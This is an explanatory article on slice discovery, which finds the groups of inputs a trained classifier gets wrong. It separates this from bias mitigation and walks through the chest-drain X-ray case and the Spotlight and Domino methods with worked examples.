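# Finding the groups on which a model errs, and how this differs from bias mitigation

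## What is an error-prone slice, and how does finding one differ from repairing a model?

A classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples to assign labels to new inputs. Its developers usually report its quality as one average, such as the share of test examples it labels correctly, but a classifier with a high average can still do very poorly on a particular group of inputs. A *slice* is a set of examples that share a characteristic, such as photographs taken at night or chest X-rays without a chest drain. A slice is *error-prone* for a given model when the model does clearly worse on it than on the data as a whole. *Slice discovery* is the search for error-prone slices that nobody labelled beforehand, and a *slice discovery method* automates this search and returns candidate slices for a person to look at. *Bias mitigation* means changing the data, the training or the model so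 that the model errs less on a disadvantaged group.

Discovery and mitigation are separate procedures with different inputs and outputs, though researchers who work on discovery usually give mitigation as a reason for it.

### A classifier that relied on chest drains

The standard example comes from radiology. A lung collapses (pneumothorax) when air leaks into the space between the lung and the chest wall. The common treatment is a chest drain, a tube that is clearly visible on an X-ray. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Dunnmon and colleagues, 2020) examined a neural network that another researcher had trained on CXR-14, a public collection of 112,120 chest X-rays. The study measured the network's performance by AUC, the probability that it gives a higher score to a randomly chosen X-ray with the disease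 than to a randomly chosen one without it. AUC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for perfect ranking. The network reached 0.87 on collapsed lungs overall, in line with the published result for its design, but 0.94 on those with a drain and only 0.77 on those without.

About 80% of the collapsed-lung cases in the test set had a drain, which is why the overall figure looked respectable. The model did better on these patients, but they had already been diagnosed and treated. An automatic alarm would be worth having for patients without a drain, who may be in danger of dying.

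The reason is the ordinary training method, called *empirical risk minimisation* (ERM). The loss of an example is a number that grows as the model's prediction gets further from the correct label, and ERM adjusts the model to lower the average loss over all training examples. This average doesn't depend on how the model arrives at an answer. If most collapsed lungs come with a tube, a model that detects tubes has a low average loss, and a tube is far easier to detect than a small collapse, which even radiologists often miss.

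The link between drain and diagnosis is a *spurious correlation*, which holds in the training data but need not hold in use. *FACTS* (Yenamandra, Ramesh and colleagues, 2023) gives a working definition with two conditions. The attribute must be easier to learn than the label, and a large share of the examples with the attribute (typically at least 70% in the paper's experiments) must carry one particular label. Its example is a classifier that distinguishes chickens from airplanes. Most airplanes are photographed in the sky and most chickens on the ground, so the background nearly determines the label, and the classifier is likely to mislabel a chicken in the air as an airplane.

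Examples that follow the correlation are *bias-aligned*. In the X-ray case, these are collapsed lungs with a drain and uncollapsed lungs without one. Examples that go against it are *bias-conflicting*. These are collapsed lungs without a drain, which the model tends to miss, and uncollapsed lungs with a drain, which it tends to label as collapsed. *Learning from Failure* (2020), an early work to use these terms, reports an experiment in which an ordinarily trained model scored 100% on bias-aligned images and 50% on bias-conflicting ones. Bias-conflicting examples are defined by the data alone, so they are not necessarily error-prone, which depends on how a particular model performs. A good enough model could handle them well.

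The drain problem also affects newer models. Sourget, Restrepo and colleagues (2025), in *Fairness and Robustness of CLIP-Based Models for Chest X-rays*, tested six *vision-language models*, which can match images with text. Five of the six did better when the collapsed lungs had drains. The sixth, CXR-CLIP, is a weak exception, because it detected collapsed lungs no better than guessing on a different set of X-rays. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2026), in *Look What the Probes Dragged In! Real-World Chest X-ray Shortcuts in MedCLIP*, later found a smaller gap for MedCLIP, one of the five. They trained a simple classifier on top of the model's image encoder and measured an AUC of 0.840 with drains and 0.812 without.

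*Do comprehensive deep learning algorithms suffer from hidden stratification?* (Seah, Tang and colleagues, 2021) reports a counterexample. A commercial system evaluated on 2,557 X-ray studies did no worse on patients without drains. Its developers had trained it on labels for 124 separate findings, including chest drains. Most of the evaluators worked for the vendor, and they credit the detailed labels without having trained a comparison model that lacked them. Their explanation is still plausible, because training a system to report drains and collapsed lungs as separate findings rewards it less for confusing the two.

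### Why a list of errors is not a slice

Suppose a hospital has 1,000 X-rays that all show a collapsed lung, and a model that detects the collapse in some of them.

| | X-rays | Correct | Errors | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With a drain | 900 | 855 | 45 | 95% |
| Without a drain | 100 | 40 | 60 | 40% |
| All | 1,000 | 895 | 105 | 89.5% |

Anyone with this table can see that X-rays without a drain make up a tenth of the data but account for 57% of the errors. The *worst-group accuracy*, the model's accuracy on the group where it does worst, is 40%.

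Without a record of who had a drain, the developer has only an accuracy of 89.5% and 105 misread X-rays. Someone looking through those errors would see drains in 45 of them, along with blurred films, patients in odd positions and perhaps some wrong labels, but nothing to indicate that a missing drain matters. The slice is all 100 X-rays without a drain, including the 40 that the model read correctly. Those 40 are not among the errors, and without them the developer cannot calculate the group's error rate.

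Real error lists are messy. *The Spotlight* (d'Eon et al., 2021) examined the highest-loss examples in several datasets. Among photographs of faces, these were an unstructured mix of covered faces, poor lighting, blur and bad framing. Among product reviews, almost all had the wrong star rating, which indicates faulty labels and reveals very little about the model.

To group errors into slices, a method needs to tell which examples are similar. Most use an *embedding*, which represents each input as a list of numbers that act as coordinates, with similar inputs close together. A neural network produces one as a by-product, in the values of its last hidden layer (512 of them in the face classifier that d'Eon and colleagues trained). A *cross-modal embedding* puts images and text in the same space, so that one can measure how close a phrase such as "a lung without a tube" is to a given X-ray.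 CLIP, a widely used vision-language model, provides such a space.

If the 100 X-rays without a drain sit near one another in the embedding, a procedure can find a region where the error rate is 60% without any record of drains. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues tried a crude version of this. They grouped the real collapsed-lung X-rays into a few clusters by similarity and compared a cluster that had many errors with one that had few. Drains appeared in 17% of the X-rays in the high-error cluster and 84% of those in the low-error cluster. The same method failed on a set of bone and joint X-rays, where the clusters barely differed in the features that a radiologist had marked. This kind of search cannot find a group that is scattered across the embedding, even if the model's error rate on that group is high.

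### Known groups and hidden ones

When the groups are already known, there is no need to discover them. The best-known example is *Gender Shades* (Buolamwini and Gebru, 2018), which tested three commercial gender classifiers on photographs of 1,270 members of parliament from three African and three European countries. Each face was labelled by gender and skin type, with a dermatologist deciding the skin types. The classifiers' overall accuracy ranged from 87.9% to 93.7%, but their error rates were 20.8% to 34.7% for darker-skinned women and at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men. Darker-skinned women made up 21.3% of the faces and at least 61% of each system's errors, a pattern similar to the one in the invented X-ray table.

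The audit worked because the researchers decided in advance to check gender and skin type, and then produced the annotations. Such an annotation, called a *group label*, records which group an example belongs to and is separate from the label that the model predicts. A model might also fail on faces in profile or in shadow, and a check by gender and skin type would reveal that only by luck. Labelling many more attributes would not solve the problem, because twenty yes-or-no attributes already give more than a million possible combinations, and the attribute that matters may not be among the twenty.

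Oakden-Rayner and colleagues call this *hidden stratification*, in which the data contain unrecognised subsets of cases that can affect training, measured performance and, in medicine, what happens to patients. They distinguish three ways of looking for it. Experts can list more subgroups in advance and label the test data to match, but this takes a great deal of time and misses any subgroup they don't think of. A reviewer can look for a pattern in the model's mistakes. A radiologist found the drain problem this way, after noticing how many of the missed cases had no tube. Finally, an algorithm can search for candidate groups, which a person then reviews. Slice discovery methods take this last approach.

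The same team tested whether the gaps between subgroups were just noise, using CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs sorted into 20 broad classes, each containing five narrower ones. They trained a network on the broad classes only and then scored it on the narrow ones. In some broad classes, the worst narrow class scored more than 30 percentage points below the class as a whole. Shuffling the narrow labels at random within each broad class reduced the variance between subgroups by 66% on average, so chance explains only a modest part of the original variance.

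A spurious correlation is one of several causes of an error-prone slice. Rarity is another. Removing three quarters of the dolphins from the training data lowered accuracy on dolphins from 78% to 64%, but on marine mammals as a whole only from 69% to 65%. Wrong labels concentrated in one subgroup have a similar effect. Some subgroups are also simply harder to get right. For example, a hip-fracture detector found 98.1% of all fractures but 90.0% of the subtle ones.

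Recorded information about patients often fails to reveal such gaps. In *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025) trained a model to detect enlarged hearts, broke down its results by 20 recorded attributes, including age, sex, other illnesses and visible artefacts, and found no badly served group. They then ran a simplified version of the method from *Domino* (Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues, 2022), which repeatedly found groups with accuracy below 60%, while most groups reached about 90%. These groups did not match sex, age or ethnicity, or match any other recorded attribute well, so it remains unclear what a doctor should call them.

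### The formal problem

Eyuboglu and colleagues define slice discovery by its inputs and output, and later work mostly follows their definition. The inputs are a trained classifier $h$ and a labelled dataset $D = \{(x_i, y_i)\}$, where $x_i$ is an input such as an X-ray and $y_i$ is its correct label. The dataset contains no group labels. The output is a set of *slicing functions* $\psi^{(1)}, \dots, \psi^{(k)}$. Each takes an example with its label and returns 1 if the example belongs to the slice and 0 otherwise.

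A slice then has to meet a condition on performance. In the version of Eyuboglu and colleagues, with accuracy as the measure, it reads

$$\text{accuracy inside the slice} < \text{accuracy outside the slice} - \epsilon,$$

where $\epsilon$ is a threshold that depends on the application (they used 10 percentage points to build their test cases). Yu, Zou and colleagues (2025), in *Error Slice Discovery via Manifold Compactness*, compare the slice with the whole dataset instead, and require that its average loss exceed the overall average loss by more than $\epsilon$.

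The two conditions are nearly equivalent for small slices but differ more as the slice grows. In the invented table, the error rate is 60% without a drain, 5% with one and 10.5% overall, so the gap is 55 points against the rest of the data and 49.5 points against the whole. In general, if the slice makes up a share $p$ of the data, the second gap equals the first multiplied by $(1 - p)$, because the overall average includes the slice. For a slice that covers half the data, the second gap is half the first, so a threshold of 10 points is stricter when the slice is compared with the whole.

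A performance gap alone does not make a slice useful, since the set of all 105 misread X-rays has an error rate of 100% and would pass any threshold. Every serious definition therefore adds *coherence*, the degree to which the members of a slice share one concept that a person can understand. "Collapsed lungs without a drain" is coherent to a radiologist. Coherence is harder to define precisely than a performance gap, and Yu and colleagues ask only that a slice be as coherent as possible, with no threshold. When researchers already know the true slice, because they planted it or have labels for it, they can measure coherence indirectly with *precision-at-10*, the share of a discovered slice's ten top-ranked examples that belong to the true slice. If the true slice is collapsed lungs without a drain and eight of the ten examples belong to it, the score is 0.8.

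The labelled dataset should be *held out*, meaning that the model did not train on it, because, as Yu and colleagues note, a modern network fits its training data almost perfectly. The model in the invented table might well have scored close to 100% on its own training X-rays, with and without drains, because it had memorised the difficult ones. Its errors there would be too few to form a pattern and would reveal little about new patients. Eyuboglu and colleagues use two held-out sets. They fit the slicing functions on a validation set and then apply them to a separate test set, which guards against groups that looked bad only by chance in the validation set.

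Writers in this field often say, loosely, that a method "partitions" the data. A true partition puts every example in exactly one group, but slices may overlap (an X-ray can lack a drain and also be blurred). Eyuboglu and colleagues explicitly allow overlap, even though they use the word. Some methods do not try to divide up the whole dataset. The method of d'Eon and colleagues looks only for regions of high loss, and that of Yu and colleagues extracts one slice at a time. *GH-ESD* (2025) drops yes-or-no membership, arguing that it is sensitive to noise, and instead tests whether errors increase steadily as examples fit a description more closely.

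### Finding a slice and repairing a model

d’Eon and colleagues draw the line between the two tasks by where the work happens. Mitigation methods act on errors within the training loop, while discovery brings whatever biases remain after training to the attention of a human expert.

| | Slice discovery | Bias mitigation |
|---|---|---|
| Input | A trained model and labelled held-out data, without group labels | Training data, usually with group labels or some substitute for them |
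| Output | A finding about a model or dataset | A changed model |
| Timing | After training | Before or during training, or in a further round of it |
| User | A person who must interpret the result | A developer who can alter the data or the model |
| Test of success | The slice is real and a person can understand it | Errors fall on the disadvantaged group, at an acceptable cost elsewhere |

The last row matters most in practice, because a method can pass one test and be irrelevant to the other. Suppose a developer retrains the invented X-ray model, and its accuracy becomes 92% with a drain and 60% without. Worst-group accuracy rises from 40% to 60%, while overall accuracy falls from 89.5% to 88.8%. This is probably successful mitigation, but it involves no discovery. A report that the original model misses most collapsed lungs without a drain is a successful discovery even if the model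 never changes.

Knowing where a model errs is useful even if no one repairs it. Stanford AI Lab's *Discovering systematic errors with cross-modal embeddings* gives the example of a diagnostic model that does badly on younger patients. A children's hospital that knows this can decline to use it. The same article describes a car detector that struggled with racing cars and with photographs of car interiors. Whether these errors need repair depends on who uses the detector. A self-driving car company may not care about the interiors, but a Formula 1 broadcaster would care a good deal about the racing cars.

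Mitigation often depends on someone having already identified the groups. *Beyond Metadata* (2026) notes that training methods that protect the worst-off group generally assume the groups are known, and that discovery can supply them without replacing those methods. Meeting this assumption can take a lot of work, as the drain example shows. *Prevalence calibration as shortcut mitigation* (2026) aimed to reduce a model's reliance on drains in CheXpert, a large X-ray collection that does not record them. Someone first had to know that drains needed labelling. The researchers then obtained drain labels for a subset, trained a second network to detect drains, ran it over the rest of the frontal X-rays and discarded every image on which it was unsure. Labels made this way can be wrong. Pedersen and colleagues inspected five images from another collection with automatic drain labels, and in three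 of them found a drain that the label had missed.

The distinction is less clear for some methods. Yenamandra and colleagues point to a family of mitigation methods that find likely trouble spots as an intermediate step. These methods train a first model, then give the examples it misclassified more weight in a second round of training. No person sees a slice, and the examples given more weight need not have anything in common. Applied to errors like those in the invented table, the procedure would give more weight to all 105 X-rays, including the 45 that do show a drain.

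## How does Spotlight locate a region of high loss?

Spotlight (d'Eon et al., FAccT 2022) reweights examples, as some mitigation methods do, but gives weight only to those within one compact region of the embedding. It searches for the region where the model's average loss is highest, and a person then looks at the examples there to work out what they share.

### Weights around a centre

For each held-out example, Spotlight uses the loss and the embedding from the network's last hidden layer. It needs neither group labels nor the input itself, so the same procedure works for photographs, reviews and film ratings. It relies on the assumption that inputs with nearby embeddings resemble each other in a way a person would recognise. d'Eon and colleagues found support for this assumption in most of their experiments, but they do not know how much it depends on how a network is built and trained.

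A spotlight has a centre $\mu$, which is a point in the embedding, and a precision $\tau$, which controls its size. An example at position $x_i$ gets the weight

$$k_i = \max(1 - \tau \lVert x_i - \mu \rVert^2,\ 0),$$

where $\lVert x_i - \mu \rVert$ is its distance from the centre. The weight is 1 at the centre, falls as the distance grows, and is 0 from a distance of $1/\sqrt{\tau}$ outwards. A spotlight is therefore a ball with a soft edge, and a larger $\tau$ makes it smaller.

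The aim is to choose $\mu$ and $\tau$ so that the weighted average of the losses $\ell_i$ is as high as possible, provided that the weights add up to at least $S$, the *spotlight size*:

$$\max_{\mu,\,\tau}\ \frac{\sum_i k_i \ell_i}{\sum_i k_i} \quad \text{subject to} \quad \sum_i k_i \ge S.$$

Take five examples on a line, with an average loss of 0.52, and let $S = 1.5$. The table compares three possible spotlights.

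| Position | Loss | Weight (centre 3.5, τ = 1) | Weight (centre 4, τ = 0.5) | Weight (centre 4, τ = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 1.0 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 4 | 1.2 | 0.75 | 1 | 1 |
| Total weight | | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1 |
| Weighted average loss | | 1.10 | 1.13 | 1.20 |

With its centre at 3.5, the spotlight gives the last two points equal weight and has a loss of 1.1, more than twice the average. Moving the centre to 4 and widening the ball raises the loss to 1.13. This is the highest loss possible under the constraint, because no point can have a weight above 1, so the worst point can supply at most 1 of the required total weight of 1.5. Without the constraint, the spotlight could shrink onto the worst point alone, as in the last column, and reach 1.2. It would then have found a single error, quite possibly a mislabelled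 example, rather than a group.

### Shrinking from the whole dataset

The search for $\mu$ and $\tau$ uses Adam, a standard optimiser that improves its solution in many small steps. To make this workable, d’Eon and colleagues replace the strict limit on total weight with a penalty, which they subtract from the weighted loss:

$$p = C\left(\frac{\sum_i k_i - (S + w)}{w}\right)^2 \quad \text{when } \sum_i k_i < S + w, \text{ and } 0 \text{ otherwise.}$$

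The formula printed in the paper lacks this condition and would also penalise large spotlights, but the accompanying text shows that the condition is intended. The constant $C$ is large compared with typical losses, for example 1 for a model with two classes and 10 for one with thousands. The penalty starts at a margin $w$ above the limit, and this margin shrinks as the search goes on.

At the start, $w = N - S$, where $N$ is the number of examples, so only a spotlight that gives every example full weight avoids any penalty. The search therefore begins with a very diffuse spotlight centred at the origin, with $\tau = 0.0001$. In the five-point example, its total weight is 4.997 out of 5. Over 5,000 steps, $w$ falls to 5% of $S$, allowing the spotlight to contract around examples with high losses. In the example, $w$ ends at 0.075, at which point a spotlight on the worst point alone would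 gain 0.07 in loss but incur a penalty of about 59 with $C = 1$.

The diffuse start matters because an example outside the ball has a weight of exactly 0, and a small move of the centre usually leaves it at 0. A search that began with a small ball would therefore get no signal from errors elsewhere. The team made the penalty gradual after first trying penalties that applied only when the total weight fell below $S$, which frequently left the search stuck on poor solutions. The final version is not guaranteed to find the worst region, but each spotlight took less than a minute on a single graphics processor, and the running time grows only in proportion to the number of examples.

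To find a second region, the method discounts the losses that the first spotlight already covered and runs again. The new losses are

$$\ell_i' = \left(1 - \frac{k_i}{\max_j k_j}\right)\ell_i.$$

After the spotlight centred at 3.5, the losses of the last two points both drop to 0. After the slightly better one centred at 4, the worst point's loss drops to 0 but its neighbour's only halves, to 0.5. This is still the highest loss in the set, so the next spotlight would include the neighbour again. The team saw such overlap in one of their tests, where later spotlights added few new examples. They suggest repeating the procedure until the spotlights have low losses or no recognisable theme, and they report three to five spotlights for each dataset.

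A person has to choose $S$, since no formula measures whether a group is meaningful. On a set of face photographs, spotlights covering 0.1%, 0.5%, 2% and 10% of the data had average losses of 1.51, 0.91, 0.70 and 0.56. The smallest was hard to describe, and the largest included many faces that the model handled reasonably well. d’Eon and colleagues chose 2% for images, which a person can scan by eye, and 5% for other data, where they needed summary statistics to see a pattern.

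The choice of minimum size can make a large difference. Plumb, Johnson and colleagues (2022), in *Towards a More Rigorous Science of Blindspot Discovery in Image Classification Models*, trained classifiers with wrong labels on chosen groups of images, so they knew where each model would fail. In their tuning runs on computer-generated images, Spotlight found 88% of these planted weaknesses with a minimum size of 1% or 2%, but only about half with 0.5% or 4%. The 1% and 2% settings did equally well on average, but differed markedly in how well they found narrowly and broadly defined weaknesses. A developer who doesn't know the weaknesses in advance can't tune the size this way, and is probably better off trying several.

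### What the spotlights contained

The original experiments compare spotlights with a plain list of the highest-loss examples and with the clusters produced by GEORGE, a 2020 mitigation method that first clusters the examples of each class separately.

The face photographs came from FairFace, a collection of about 100,000 images with roughly equal numbers from seven racial groups. d’Eon and colleagues trained a network to predict the gender that annotators had perceived, then ran Spotlight on held-out images. The first spotlight consisted mostly of faces in profile, the second of young children, and the third of shadowed or partly covered faces. The fourth contained Black people in poor light, and the fifth contained Asian faces. The spotlights differed in demographic make-up according to FairFace's age and race labels, which the method did not use. FairFace has no labels for profile views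 or shadows. The faces in each of GEORGE's worst clusters had little in common except their gender label.

On ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, the spotlights for a widely used pre-trained network gathered images from many classes that shared a theme, such as cluttered workplaces, tools, or animals half hidden in foliage. In the workplace pictures, it is unclear whether the correct label should refer to the person, the task or some object in the room. This looks like a weakness of the labelling scheme as much as of the network, and the team suggests a model that can assign several labels to one image. The list of highest-loss images had little structure and many odd labels, such as "pizza" for a squirrel holding a slice. GEORGE's clustering failed because each class had only 50 images to divide.

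The clearest discovery came from Amazon product reviews. The team ran Spotlight on a popular language model that classifies text as positive or negative, using 20,000 reviews. They could not see a pattern by reading the reviews, so they listed the words that were unusually frequent in each spotlight. The list for the first spotlight began "que", "est", "como", "y", "las". These reviews were in Spanish, and the model, which had been trained only on English, consistently classified them as negative. The team had not expected this weakness. The obvious remedy is to restrict the model to English.

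The other two Amazon spotlights are less convincing. The team describes the second as long-winded reviews of novels, but its most distinctive words include "super", "wearing" and "bigger", which do little to suggest fiction. The third covers returns and customer service, but its distinctive words also include "que" and "las", presumably because it overlaps with the Spanish group. GEORGE did better on the Amazon reviews than on the other datasets. One of its worst clusters also contained many Spanish reviews, all of them positive, and another contained wordy reviews of novels and films.

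On MovieLens, a set of 100,000 film ratings, the three spotlights were action films with middling ratings from frequent reviewers, acclaimed dramas rated by people with little reviewing history, and unpopular films that the model overrated. The individual examples with the highest loss were mostly one-star ratings for well-liked films such as *Pulp Fiction*. GEORGE's two worst clusters also consisted of low ratings where the model had predicted high ones. GEORGE clusters each class separately, and the class in this task is the rating, so it cannot group a two-star rating with a five-star one, even when the model errs on both for the same reason.

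To avoid cherry-picking, the team also reports weaker results on two other datasets. On 6,000 chest X-rays labelled as pneumonia or healthy, the spotlights picked out images with a letter "R" at the side and images with very high contrast, but both patterns were also easy to spot in the list of highest-loss images. The researchers were not radiologists and could not tell whether the other spotlights had a medical theme. On a set of questions about Wikipedia articles, the spotlights found two difficult topics, packet switching and civil disobedience, but little other structure.

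### One region at a time, without a name

Ordinary clustering partitions the data and can split a region of high loss among several clusters, whereas Spotlight considers only the points inside the ball. d'Eon and colleagues compared Spotlight with a Gaussian mixture model, a clustering method that fits a fixed number of normal distributions to the data without using the losses. On FairFace, ImageNet and MovieLens, the first spotlight had a higher average loss than any of the clusters. On the Amazon reviews, two clusters had a higher average loss than the first spotlight, but they contained considerably fewer reviews.

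A spotlight can also include examples from more than one class, as the ImageNet results show. But the loss does not distinguish between types of error, as Eyuboglu and colleagues point out. A spotlight on chest X-rays could mix collapsed lungs that the model missed with healthy lungs that it flagged, and these errors may need different explanations.

Spotlight returns weights but doesn't name the groups it finds, so people decide what the high-weight examples have in common. Their descriptions can vary even within one paper. The second FairFace spotlight is "young children" in the text of the 2022 version and "Asian children" in the figure. Konforti, Espinosa Zarlenga and colleagues (2026) object in *CB-SLICE* that Spotlight identifies slices without explaining their causes. Most of the original evidence is the developers' own interpretation of examples, but they released their code and the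 spotlight weights, so others can look at the same images and reviews.

The 2022 paper also tests the methods on errors planted in known groups, so the results don't depend on anyone's interpretation. It used 3,000 ImageNet photographs in ten broad classes, each containing six narrower classes of 50 images. In each of 600 runs, the team picked a narrow class, such as Chihuahuas, and gave its images random broad labels, so that the network's predictions for them would often count as wrong. They scored each method by F1, which combines the share of returned images that belong to the planted group with the share of that group returned, and is 1 for a perfect match. Spotlight typically scored around 0.7. The mixture model sometimes matched this but often did much worse, and GEORGE scored lower still, because the planted errors were spread over several classes. The test is probably easy for Spotlight,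 because a network trained on ImageNet has already learned to place Chihuahuas near one another.

A spurious correlation could be much harder to find. d'Eon and colleagues give the example of a network that classifies birds as land birds or water birds by looking at the background. Its last layer would mostly represent backgrounds, so both kinds of bird on land might lie mixed together, and no ball could isolate the misclassified water birds. The same could happen to collapsed lungs without a drain, if the network places them among healthy lungs. A model may therefore still have a weakness when Spotlight finds none.

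Later comparisons with Domino have given mixed results. Plumb and colleagues found that Spotlight recovered 79% of planted weaknesses in computer-generated images and Domino 64%, but in real photographs Spotlight recovered only 14% and Domino 38%. On the benchmark built for Domino, Yu and colleagues measured Spotlight's precision-at-10 as 32.3% for slices caused by a correlation and 28.7% for rare slices, compared with 36.2% and 52.5% for Domino. Spotlight's developers suspect that the original Domino experiments used too low a learning rate, which sets the size of each optimisation step. Eyuboglu and colleagues report using the released code's default rate and its default of 1,000 steps, a fifth of the number in the Spotlight paper. This dispute does not explain why Plumb and colleagues found Spotlight better on generated images but worse on photographs. They attribute the difference partly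 to Domino's use of CLIP, whose training data probably resemble ordinary photographs more than drawings of coloured squares.

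## How does Domino group errors and name them?

Spotlight's users must separate one type of error from another and work out what the examples in a region have in common. Domino (Eyuboglu et al., 2022) tries to do both for them. It places each held-out example in an embedding space shared with text, sorts the examples into groups with a statistical model, and picks a phrase to describe each of the groups on which the classifier does worst.

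### An embedding from outside the classifier

Domino takes its embedding from a separate model, whereas Spotlight uses the classifier's own last layer. For photographs, Domino uses CLIP, a model trained on 400 million images with accompanying text. Because the embedding comes from a separate model, Domino needs only predictions from the classifier, so a developer can run it on a commercial model without access to its internals. A separate embedding may also distinguish groups that the classifier confuses, such as land birds and water birds photographed on land.

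The embedding has to suit the data, and CLIP is likely to represent X-rays poorly. Eyuboglu and colleagues therefore trained two embeddings on chest X-rays paired with radiologists' reports, and another on 6,254 electroencephalograms (EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity) paired with neurologists' reports. The data under examination don't need text, but training the embedding requires similar examples that are paired with text.

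### Sorting examples by content and by error

The second step fits a *mixture model*, which treats the data as a blend of several groups. Each group is a candidate slice $j$ with a share $\pi_j$ of the data and a centre and spread in the embedding. It also has label probabilities $p_j$ and prediction probabilities $\hat p_j$, which are the frequencies of each true label and each predicted label in the slice. In a slice of missed collapsed lungs, for example, "collapsed" might have probability 0.95 among the true labels but 0.10 among the predictions.

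Domino looks for the values that maximise

$$\sum_i \log \sum_j \pi_j\, N_j(z_i)\, p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\, \hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}.$$

Here $z_i$ is the embedding of example $i$, $y_i$ is its true label and $\hat y_i$ is the classifier's prediction. $N_j(z_i)$ is the density at $z_i$ of a normal distribution around the centre of slice $j$. With $\gamma = 1$, the formula is the ordinary log-likelihood of the data. This likelihood is high when examples lie near the centres of slices whose usual label and prediction match their own.

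The fitting procedure, *expectation-maximisation*, alternates between two calculations. The first works out how far each example belongs to each slice, given the current values:

$$r_{ij} = \frac{\pi_j\, N_j(z_i)\, p_j(y_i)^{\gamma}\, \hat p_j(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}}{\sum_m \pi_m\, N_m(z_i)\, p_m(y_i)^{\gamma}\, \hat p_m(\hat y_i)^{\gamma}}.$$

The second calculation updates every slice from its members, weighted by $r_{ij}$. The new centre is the weighted average of their embeddings, and the new probability of predicting "collapsed" is the weighted share of examples that the classifier labelled that way. The two calculations repeat until the total hardly changes.

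The slices Domino finds depend on its starting point. Grouping examples by their embeddings alone produced slices that mixed, for example, false alarms with correct detections, so Domino starts from the *confusion matrix*, a table that crosses true labels with predicted ones. With two classes, the table has four cells: correct detections, missed cases, false alarms and correct rejections. Each candidate slice begins with examples almost entirely from one cell, plus a little random noise so that slices starting from the same cell can diverge.

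The formula also favours pure slices because it assumes that label and prediction are independent within a slice. In a group where the classifier gets both healthy and collapsed lungs right, the prediction follows the label closely, so two slices fit the group better than one.

Unlike Spotlight, the mixture covers the whole dataset, including regions where the classifier does well. Domino therefore fits more slices than it needs, 25 in the experiments, and keeps those with the largest gap between predictions and labels:

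$$\sum_c \lvert \hat p_j(c) - p_j(c) \rvert,$$

where the sum runs over the classes $c$. The slice of missed collapses above has a gap of 1.7, out of a possible 2. This measure has a blind spot. If half of a slice were missed collapses and the other half false alarms, both the labels and the predictions would be 50% "collapsed". The gap would be 0 even though every prediction was wrong. The starting point makes such a slice unlikely, but nothing in the formula rules it out.

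### The weight given to errors

The exponent $\gamma$ sets how much labels and predictions count compared with the embedding. Suppose an X-ray lies midway between two slices that have the same size, spread and label probabilities. The classifier has labelled it "healthy", a prediction with probability 0.9 in the first slice and 0.2 in the second. Everything else cancels, so the X-ray belongs to the first slice with probability

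$$\frac{0.9^{\gamma}}{0.9^{\gamma} + 0.2^{\gamma}}.$$

| γ | Weight for the first slice | Weight for the second slice | Probability of the first slice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 50% |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.2 | 82% |
| 10 | 0.35 | 0.0000001 | almost 100% |

At $\gamma = 0$, Domino would be an ordinary clustering method that ignores errors. Eyuboglu and colleagues used 10.

A value of 10 is less extreme than it looks in this example, because the embedding has many coordinates and can easily outweigh a single prediction. If the X-ray were closer to the second slice, the two slices would tie once its squared distances to their centres, in units of the variance, differed by $2\gamma \ln(0.9/0.2)$, which is about 3 for $\gamma = 1$ and 30 for $\gamma = 10$. Domino usually compresses large embeddings to 128 coordinates, so at $\gamma = 1$ an average difference of 0.02 per coordinate would cancel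 the effect of the prediction. The team saw a similar problem with a simpler approach, which adds the loss to the embedding as one more coordinate and then clusters as usual. It often failed to find the weak slices, probably because the other coordinates outweighed the loss.

Classifiers often give a probability instead of a firm answer. In that case, Domino's source code averages over the possible predictions. If the classifier gave the X-ray a 70% probability of being healthy, the 0.9 in the example would become 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.1 = 0.66, and the 0.2 would become 0.38. The X-ray would then belong to the first slice with probability 63% at $\gamma = 1$ and 99.6% at $\gamma = 10$.

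The best $\gamma$ depends on the data. The developers advise lowering it when slices look incoherent and raising it when the classifier does not do badly on them. The code has separate weights for labels and predictions, both 1 by default. In a worked demonstration in *An Introduction to Slice Discovery with Domino*, Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues set both to 40 for one classifier and 20 for another.

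With a high $\gamma$, an example's slice depends heavily on whether the classifier got it right. Two nearly identical X-rays can end up in different slices if the classifier got only one of them wrong, so the error rate in a slice can be much higher than the error rate on the concept the slice seems to represent. Plumb and colleagues illustrate this general problem with a classifier that is 90% accurate on pictures of zebras with people. If a method returned only the misclassified 10%, its user could wrongly conclude that the classifier fails on all such pictures.

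### Picking a phrase

To describe a slice, Domino ranks phrases from a prepared list by how well they match it, rather than composing new text. For ImageNet, the team filled the template "a photo of" with each of the 10,000 most frequent words on English Wikipedia. For CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits, they wrote 30 templates and had a language model fill the gaps 100,000 times, then kept the 10,000 most natural results. For medical data, they used text from doctors' reports.

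To name a slice, Domino averages the embeddings of the slice's members, weighted by membership, and subtracts the average embedding of the slice's most common class. It then takes the dot product of the result with each phrase's embedding and returns the phrase with the highest score.

Subtracting the class's average embedding keeps the class name, which the user already knows, from always scoring highest. For example, suppose an embedding has two coordinates, the first high for cars and the second high for indoor scenes. The average car is at (0.9, 0.1), and a slice of car interiors is at (0.9, 0.4). The phrase "a photo of a car" is at (1, 0), and "a photo of an interior" is at (0, 1). Without the subtraction, the car phrase scores 0.9 and the interior phrase 0.4. The subtraction moves the slice to (0, 0.3), so the car phrase scores 0 and the interior phrase 0.3.

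Eyuboglu and colleagues demonstrate the whole procedure on the car detector mentioned earlier, a ready-made classifier tested on 50,000 ImageNet pictures. It ranked the pictures almost perfectly, with an AUC of 99.77%, and made 155 errors. The errors had no obvious pattern, and some came from mislabeled cars. Domino's phrases for one slice of 15 pictures suggested car interiors, which the pictures did show. Besides the racing cars, other slices contained off-road cars, vintage trucks and police vehicles. The pictures in another slice seem to have nothing in common.

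A phrase chosen this way describes how a slice differs from the rest of its class, but that difference may not be what causes the errors. The phrase also has to come from the list, so if the list has no suitable phrase for a slice, Domino will give it an unsuitable one.

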